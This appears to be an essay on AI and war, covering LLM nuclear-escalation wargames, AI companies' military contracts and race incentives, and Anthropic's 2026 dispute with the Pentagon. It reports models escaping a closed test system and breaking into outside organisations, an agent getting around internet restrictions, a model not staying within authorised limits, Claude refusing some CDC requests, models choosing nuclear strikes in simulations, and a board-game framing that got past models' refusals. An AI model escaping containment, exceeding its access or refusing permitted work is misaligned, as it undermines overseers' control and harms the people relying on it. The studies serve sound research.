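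Speed can also widen a war that has already begun. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American software hunted DF-26 launchers during a war over Taiwan, it might not be able to tell which ones had nuclear warheads. Beijing could take the loss of nuclear launchers as the start of an attempt to disarm it. At the pace of the first day in Iran, hundreds of strikes could land before diplomats had dealt with the first mistake. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could help third parties, as well as the countries at war, spread deception and propaganda on a large scale. A government with only minutes to decide would find it hard to spot a fake.

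### Rivera's eight nations

Researchers have put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into simulated crises to study how software might behave if governments handed it such decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first of these tests. Each simulation had eight invented nations, loosely based on real ones, and the same model played all eight. The team tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team ran ten simulations per model from each of three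 starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

Each action counted towards an escalation score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for a neutral act, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount over the 14 days in any scenario, and all five models built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average score in the neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156 percent. (The paper gives 256 percent, but the final score is 2.56 times the first.) Nuclear attacks made up 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions in the neutral scenario, and it once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, the share was about 0.2 percent. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons.

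A model can get a high escalation score without using violence. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 with no violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.44 even though it carried out violent and nuclear attacks. GPT-4 took about three times as many actions, and many small provocations can add up to more points than a rare attack.

Rivera and colleagues offer their results as an illustration, not a forecast. They gave the nations conflicting goals, such as regaining old territory, and they acknowledge that different prompts or further training could have made the models more or less aggressive. The models they tested are also several generations old.

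### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models under more pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Whenever a player chose an action on the nuclear part of the ladder, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would push it one to three steps higher.

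Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, or 20 of the 21. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser steps that GPT-5.2 had picked. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. In nine open-ended games, the players knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end would win. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's line for tactical nuclear use in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different stories, some more frightening, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate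 the two effects. The deadlines did not reduce the time the models had to consider each move, so the games do not test the loss of review time in the table above.

### Why the 95 percent figure proves less than it seems to

Payne counts every step from 450 upwards on his numbered ladder as tactical nuclear use. But steps 850 and 950 are threats, in which a state targets the enemy's cities or prepares to fire. Claude explained in one game that such a threat would put the most pressure on its opponent "while staying below actual nuclear use". A game in which a model made such a threat but nobody fired would apparently still count towards the 95 percent. Other games may have passed step 450 by accident. The share of games in which a model chose to fire a nuclear weapon could therefore be lower than 95 percent, though Payne's published tables do not show by how much.

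The rules also rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher step on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' steps, and a side with enough territory won outright. The models received information about changes in territory but not the numbers on the ladder. A threat against cities counted at its full value only after one side had crossed the 450 threshold.

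The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". A model's decision to strike in that scenario may reflect only the instructions it was given.

Payne answers the charge of steering the models by arguing that all three had the same briefings and played both sides, yet still behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the models differ, but much weaker evidence of how often any of them would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government. The models also had nothing to lose, and we do not infer from people firing nuclear missiles in computer games that they would do so in office.

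### Newer models and human players

Two studies from August 2026 tested newer models, though neither repeated Payne's game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers from a Washington think tank and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems. They asked eight American and Chinese models what a state should do in 76 crisis scenarios, each a single multiple-choice question with no opponent. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent.

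Jensen and colleagues' 2 percent is a share of answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of games, so the gap between them is narrower than it looks. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 percent of games would contain at least one. A model that rarely recommends an attack could still do so at some point in a long crisis.

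Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might bring the opposite advice. The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the states' real policies.

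Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that the language of the analysis can affect whether a model chooses a nuclear launch. The models advised a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching always won, and the prompt did not mention civilians or morality. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When an otherwise English prompt specified which language to reason in, it launched in 93 percent of runs with English specified and 37 percent with Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Several models refuse if a user asks them directly whether to launch, but Touchent avoided these refusals by presenting the decision as a move in a board game, which suggests that they are weak protection.

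None of these three studies had human players, so they cannot show whether models are more warlike than people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a US-China crisis, with no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. In the acted discussions, the players hardly responded to one another.

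A better test for actual command would treat the model as an adviser. Researchers could give a model's recommendations to some teams of officers but not others, and compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for research on how people and models decide together, and for expert answers to the questions in their own study. Until such results exist, the games are better evidence that a model's advice is unstable than that a model would start a war. That instability is already a good reason not to rely on a single answer from a model in a crisis.

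### Could AI calm a crisis?

AI might also make crises less dangerous. Rendall and colleagues note that it could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements, and be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human judgement. Sarah Kreps hopes for better forecasts of a rival's reactions, which could also help.

The case is most convincing for warning. Software could have compared the 1979 alarm with the radar and satellite records in seconds. If B in the timeline had such a tool, three minutes might be enough to recognise a false alarm. AI can give back some of the time that a rival's AI takes away, provided the government uses it to check alarms and not only to strike faster. But a rival would have reason to deceive the tool, and Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that clever manipulation can mislead frontier models. Monitoring software that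 helps an inspector find missile launchers can also help an attacker target them.

It is less clear that removing emotion would help, because calm confidence in a wrong estimate can cause a war, as panic can. When Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, most of his advisers initially favoured air strikes. He took six days to announce a naval blockade instead, and recordings of his advisers' meetings during the crisis run to 43 hours. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had tactical nuclear weapons. Payne thinks that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded, and a machine would not feel it. In earlier work that Rendall and colleagues cite, Payne also argued that an AI programmed to assume a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes in that crisis that the officials avoided.

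### The "dead hand" and weaker states

The Soviet Union used partial automation to give its leaders more time. Its Perimeter system, known in the West as the "dead hand", entered service in 1985. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the high command stopped answering, a rocket could fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. According to Soviet veterans, though, planners rejected a fully automatic version and left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

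Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less hasty, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they are dead have less reason to launch at the first warning. Perimeter also waited for actual explosions, whereas an AI warning system might predict an attack from fuel deliveries, troop movements and radio traffic. A state that launched missiles based on such predictions could start a war over a false one.

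Rendall and colleagues think automated nuclear launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A country with submarines safely at sea can absorb an attack and then decide what to do, but one with a few dozen launchers on land, facing a rival whose AI keeps getting better at finding them, may fear that it must fire at once or lose them. Automation could also make its threats more believable. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which indicate that automated nuclear threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control.

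According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control nuclear use. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law orders a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, although this may mean a standing order to officers rather than a launch by computer.

A weak state that removes its officers from the launch decision may protect its deterrent, but it also raises the risk of an accidental launch. For example, if its warning system produces a convincing false alarm once in every 1,000 days of high alert, and officers would catch nine out of ten, the chance of an accidental launch in a ten-day crisis is about 0.1 percent with the officers and 1 percent without them. If its rival automates in the same way, the combined risk is about 2 percent. The rival may be able to reduce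 that risk by making the weaker state's launchers less vulnerable, for instance by giving up some of its own ability to hunt them.

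## Why AI companies take military work and invoke national security

Governments buy much of their military AI from companies that are also racing one another. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one between the United States and China and the other among a few companies. Company managers often reason as governments do, although losing would not expose them to invasion. They expect that if they refuse military work or slow down, a competitor will take their place.

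### Two suppliers and one contract

Suppose a defence ministry wants an AI model that it can use for any lawful purpose. Companies A and B could each supply one, but both would rather forbid one lawful use, such as attacks that no person has approved. The contract is worth 10 without this limit and 8 with it, and the companies share it equally if they offer the same terms. If either company drops the limit, the disputed use goes ahead and lowers each company's result by 4, whichever supplied the model, because the public blames the whole industry for accidents and both companies' leaders dislike the use. These numbers are invented, and each cell lists A's result first.

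| | B keeps the limit | B drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 4, 4 | −4, 6 |
| **A drops the limit** | 6, −4 | 1, 1 |

If B drops its limit and A keeps its own, A loses the contract and ends up with −4. If A drops its limit too, it gets 1, which is half the contract minus its loss from the disputed use. Refusing therefore leaves A 5 worse off and doesn't prevent the disputed use. If B keeps its limit, A still gains 2 by dropping its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both companies drop their limits and end up with 1.

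If a rule held both companies to the limit, each would get 4, and the ministry would have to accept the limit, do without the model or look for another supplier. But if a third company, C, were willing to supply the model without the limit, A and B would each get −4. A shared limit therefore works only if it covers every supplier that can do the job.

A less capable substitute might be enough for the ministry. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. If so, a limit that every leading company kept might only delay the disputed use by months. The delay could be longer because somebody would have to adapt the open model for classified networks and maintain it there, and because some of the strongest open models are Chinese.

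Companies have an advantage over states because a legislature can impose the same limit on all of them at once, whereas Herz's rival groups had no authority above them. But the customer asking for no limit is part of the same government. The companies can't easily set a shared limit themselves either, because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on which terms to refuse.

The example also assumes that A's and B's models are equally good. If A's model is much better, its refusal leaves the ministry with a worse product or a longer wait, and A may be able to negotiate. A refusal is therefore most likely to matter when the company with the best model makes it, and that company also has the most business to lose.

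### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

In the best-known real case, Google began supplying image-recognition software in 2017 to Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse drone video. When this became public in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but it remained open to other military work such as cybersecurity.

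After Google withdrew from Project Maven, other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal may have slowed the project, but nobody has shown by how much.

Other companies later relaxed their limits. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. That December, it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms maker, to improve defences against drones.

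Meta had also prohibited military uses in the terms for Llama, its family of openly released models. In November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Anyone could download the model, so the ban had depended on voluntary compliance.

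Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In July the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

The order of events fits the example, in which each company's willingness to supply the military makes refusal less useful for the others, but it doesn't prove that competition was the main reason. The war in Ukraine had also made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and language models had become much more useful to armed forces since 2018.

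### What the contracts are worth

The money alone seems too small to explain the companies' interest. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the commentator thezvi, Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so the contract's maximum of $200 million was about 4 percent of a year's sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, and the same maximum equalled about 26 hours of sales. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so for it $200 million was less than five hours of sales.

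The comparison differs for companies that specialise in government work. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts Palantir's defence contracts at up to $10 billion, and reports that Scale AI, which prepares data for training and testing models, got a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Both companies had cited China when pressing the Pentagon to spend more on AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

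A modest contract can bring a general-purpose AI company other benefits. Its staff obtain security clearances and learn how to run its models on classified networks, which helps it win the next contract. Banks and hospitals may take military use as a sign that a product is secure. Officials who rely on the company's models also have a reason to listen when it asks for faster data centre permits or looser copyright rules.

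The largest benefit to AI companies may be protection if they get into financial trouble. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *AI Arms Race 2.0* that arms-race language helps large AI firms present themselves as too strategically important to fail. A government that believed this might rescue a company it would otherwise let go bankrupt. No leading AI company has yet needed such a rescue, so this advantage is still hypothetical.

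### National survival as an argument against regulation

Companies that want lighter rules also use the argument for military research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues trace this history in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), and one of them presents much of the material in the Transformer article. An early example is the Senate testimony that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, gave in 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

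In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he said this was mainly because it focused on the largest models instead of on risky uses, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked.

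The following year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on AI policy. As Transformer notes, the company used the rivalry with China to support all its proposals, including more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they believed would help China gain superiority.

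*When the Chips Are Down* and the article make a good case that companies benefit from the idea of a race. It is harder to show that the companies caused Washington's fear of China, because American officials had their own reasons to worry, including China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer also discloses that its main funder backed two think tanks that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's China policy.

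Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) likewise traces the call to beat China largely to the industry. Companies can profit from this argument, which is a reason to check it carefully, but it could still be true. The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, therefore leaves motives aside and asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. He calls their position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a faster country can keep its lead, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the safeguards given up.

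Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. These figures compare test scores, though, and a country could have nearly equal models but far fewer chips to run them on. A short lead can also be a reason to hurry, as in Ukraine, but it doesn't provide the lasting dominance that was supposed to justify the sacrifice.

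Abiri's argument about innovation relies partly on research into environmental rules, including a review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a carmaker can sell the same design for years, while Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic earned more than 80 percent of its latest quarterly revenue from models less than six months old. A rule that delayed every release by three months could be very expensive for such a company. A duty to report accidents, or to run tests while development continues, would cost much less. Whether regulation makes a country lose its lead therefore depends on the kind of regulation.

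Abiri objects to the third assumption by arguing that deregulation creates its own security threats. He expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, then wider access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. But if AI spreads as fast as he believes, American rules for American models offer limited protection, because a dangerous capability could arrive a few months later in an open model from abroad. Rules that do not depend on the model are more robust. For example, if companies that make synthetic DNA must screen their orders, they may catch a would-be attacker whichever country's AI gave the instructions.

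China regulates its own AI companies, though the argument also tends to assume that it leaves them alone. Lawfare reports that more than 700 generative AI models had completed a filing with Chinese regulators by the end of 2025. Much of this review concerns political content, so it is not a template for safety testing, but it shows that a government can require checks before release and still have a fast-moving AI industry.

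The economist Kenneth Rogoff thinks American technology firms' main argument against regulation is the fear of losing ground to China. In *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, published in Pearls and Irritations, he replies that governments can correct an excessive rule later but may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous system. This is persuasive for rules that cause only short delays. It would be less persuasive if a rule let a hostile state gain a decisive lead, which might be just as hard to undo.

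Legislators do not always accept the industry's argument. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### A democratic lead as a safety measure

Many people in the industry argue that a lead held by democracies is itself a safety measure. If somebody is going to build very powerful AI, they would rather it were a country where courts, journalists and voters can restrain whoever controls it. In the plan that Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, as Transformer describes it, an "entente" of allied democracies would develop AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to advanced chips. Authoritarian countries could either become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits,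 or face a superior military equipped with AI.

A company that worries about safety might want to work with the Pentagon because of what an authoritarian government could do with AI. Such a government could use AI to watch its citizens and crush opposition, and no American regulator could prevent it. If that government also had the strongest armed forces, other countries would have little protection against it.

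However, a democratic lead is safe only if the leading government respects limits on its own power. Anthropic's leaders evidently do not take this for granted, since they refused to let the Pentagon use their model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei's plan could also make a race more dangerous by increasing hostility, because China's leaders would have to change their political system or face a superior army.

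The reply is even weaker as an argument against regulation. Laws that restrain powerful companies and agencies are a large part of what makes a democratic lead safer than an authoritarian one, so a country that gave up those laws to stay ahead would lose some of the benefit of its lead.

### Can one company slow down?

Anthropic once made a firm promise to put safety before competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

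This resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company stopping alone in a close race would lose customers and influence to competitors who might be less careful. But close races are also the most dangerous in the model, so the promise no longer applies when it would be most useful.

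Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills inside a closed system when the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

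OpenAI announced a wider pause in September, after another agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions count against the claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible. But most of them followed an incident, and other work continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after lifting the hold on its largest run. A company also has selfish reasons to stop when its software is breaking into other people's computers, since it may face lawsuits and investigations. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because it came before release and delayed a product the company could have sold.

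In October, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its public share sale that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, Yeni Şafak reports. Since late 2025, the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. It must pay most of this even if it releases nothing new. But thezvi notes that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It could afford to pause for a few months, though it might have trouble winning back its customers afterwards.

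Other warnings in the prospectus concern harm that a company cannot prevent by being careful itself. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic expects a serious accident at any leading developer to damage the whole industry's reputation. This is the shared harm in the two-company example, where each company suffers from the other's carelessness.

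In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, observes that companies commonly list a very wide range of risks. Listing them gives a company some protection if investors later sue, so not every warning in a prospectus is a forecast. Anthropic's admission that safety could weaken its competitive position still matters, because the company has little reason to exaggerate a commercial weakness just before selling shares.

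Anthropic's investors will not be able to force it to race. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the benefit of humanity. A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. Although this structure protects managers from impatient shareholders, Anthropic still faces pressure from competitors. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unilaterally, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to make AI that can improve AI.

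Some experts think outside measures could reduce the danger from AI competition. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about races between developers or states for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts saw a 16.6 percent chance that such competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, the average estimate fell below 10 percent. These estimates are opinions about events with no track record.

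### Pressure from staff and customers

Staff can put pressure on a company over military work, and Google's employees were in an unusually strong position to do so in 2018 because the Maven contract was small and the researchers Google risked losing could easily find work elsewhere. Protests against more valuable contracts have usually failed. Microsoft kept a contract worth up to $480 million to supply the US Army with headsets, despite an employee campaign in 2019. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

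Microsoft partly gave in to employee protests in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The protests had gone on for months, but the company acted after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Protest seems to work better when someone can document a specific use that the company has already promised not to allow, which is one reason it matters when companies drop such promises. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so another supplier may have replaced Microsoft, as happened after Google left Maven.

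Consumers can act faster than employees. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to terms with the Pentagon as Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Many people deleted ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Within days, OpenAI added wording to restrict domestic surveillance. Its staff had also objected, so it is impossible to know how much customers influenced the change.

Business customers may push a company in the opposite direction. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its conflict with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Two business clients provide about a fifth of its revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that observers widely believe they are SpaceX and Microsoft.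 Both companies also sell to the Pentagon. If they had to choose between Claude and their military contracts, Anthropic could lose far more than the $200 million it was originally offered.

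## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a military supplier when its dispute with the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin decided one of the company's two lawsuits and listed the undisputed facts. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and both prohibitions were in place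 when the department awarded the company its July 2025 contract.

### The demand and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. From 4 December to 4 March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's January strategy required the clause in every AI contract, so Michael could not exempt Anthropic without departing from a department-wide rule.

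The emails were polite, but the public exchanges were sharper. On 15 January, Amodei wrote in an email that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from doubts about how the department ran its operations. In an essay that month, he called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

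Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that he had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The threats contradicted each other as judgements about risk, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to lose. They still made sense together as bargaining tactics, because either would hurt a company that wanted to keep some control over its product.

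Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on X that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the following day, and the Washington Post reported that Maven, the software American planners used to find targets, ran partly on Claude.

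On 2 March, after the announcements, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing the risk. Hegseth made two designations under different laws on 3 March, and the letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company did not receive the full determination under the second law until 19 March.

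Challenges to the two designations go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose interference counts as a risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What counts as interference** | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| **Court** | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
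| **Ruling** | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, rather than an AI company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, Congress passes the laws, and courts can punish officials who break them, whereas nobody elects an AI company's managers. A firm that builds fighter aircraft does not choose which targets they may attack. If every software supplier could add its own rules, commanders would have to fight under many different private policies. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

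The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. A reasonable explanation for why the department didn't put that in the contract is that terms such as "autonomous" are easy to dispute and a war is a bad time to dispute them. If a ship faces more incoming drones than its crew can assess one by one, its officers should not have to wonder whether letting software choose the order of fire breaches a supplier's terms. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

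Two incidents added to the department's concern. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a software supplier about the use of Claude in a military operation. Neither incident did any known harm. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei told the department that he did not object to the operation. But a refusal that briefly delays a health official could kill people during a missile attack, and a commander who has seen one refusal has reason to plan for another.

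Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, offers a more moderate version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but punishing the first one requires further justification.

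### Anthropic's case

Anthropic claimed that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It did not claim that such weapons are always wrong. Anthropic trained Claude and knows a good deal about its faults, and the unstable advice that Jensen and colleagues got from models in crisis scenarios supports its caution. If the Pentagon disagreed, though, it could have tested Claude for the task and published or shared the results. A weapon's reliability is a factual question that can be answered without settling an argument about democracy.

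Surveillance raises a different problem, because Anthropic was worried about what the law already permits. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In the past, few analysts had time to read it all. A model could combine millions of these legally bought records into a profile of where each person goes, whom they meet and what they read. Amodei told Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, supported this argument in a brief they filed with the appeals court in March (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

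The stronger of Anthropic's two arguments against the "all lawful uses" clause is that the clause offers no protection where the law has a gap. The government that wants to use the model is also the first to interpret the law. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change without congressional approval.

However, a gap in the law does not mean that a company should fill it. Congress could restrict the purchase of personal data or write Anthropic's two exclusions into law, which would bind every supplier even if its management changed. People who welcome Anthropic's limits might also dislike the next company's. For example, a supplier might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan because it sells other products in China.

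Anthropic says it never tried to stop the Pentagon from doing these things and only declined to supply the tool. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The offer is strong evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. But it only partly solves the department's problem, because replacing a model inside targeting software takes months and a war may start before the replacement is ready.

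### Why Judge Lin struck down the first designation

On 26 March, Lin barred the government from enforcing its measures while the case went on. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the measures were retaliation for Anthropic's speech and therefore violated the First Amendment.

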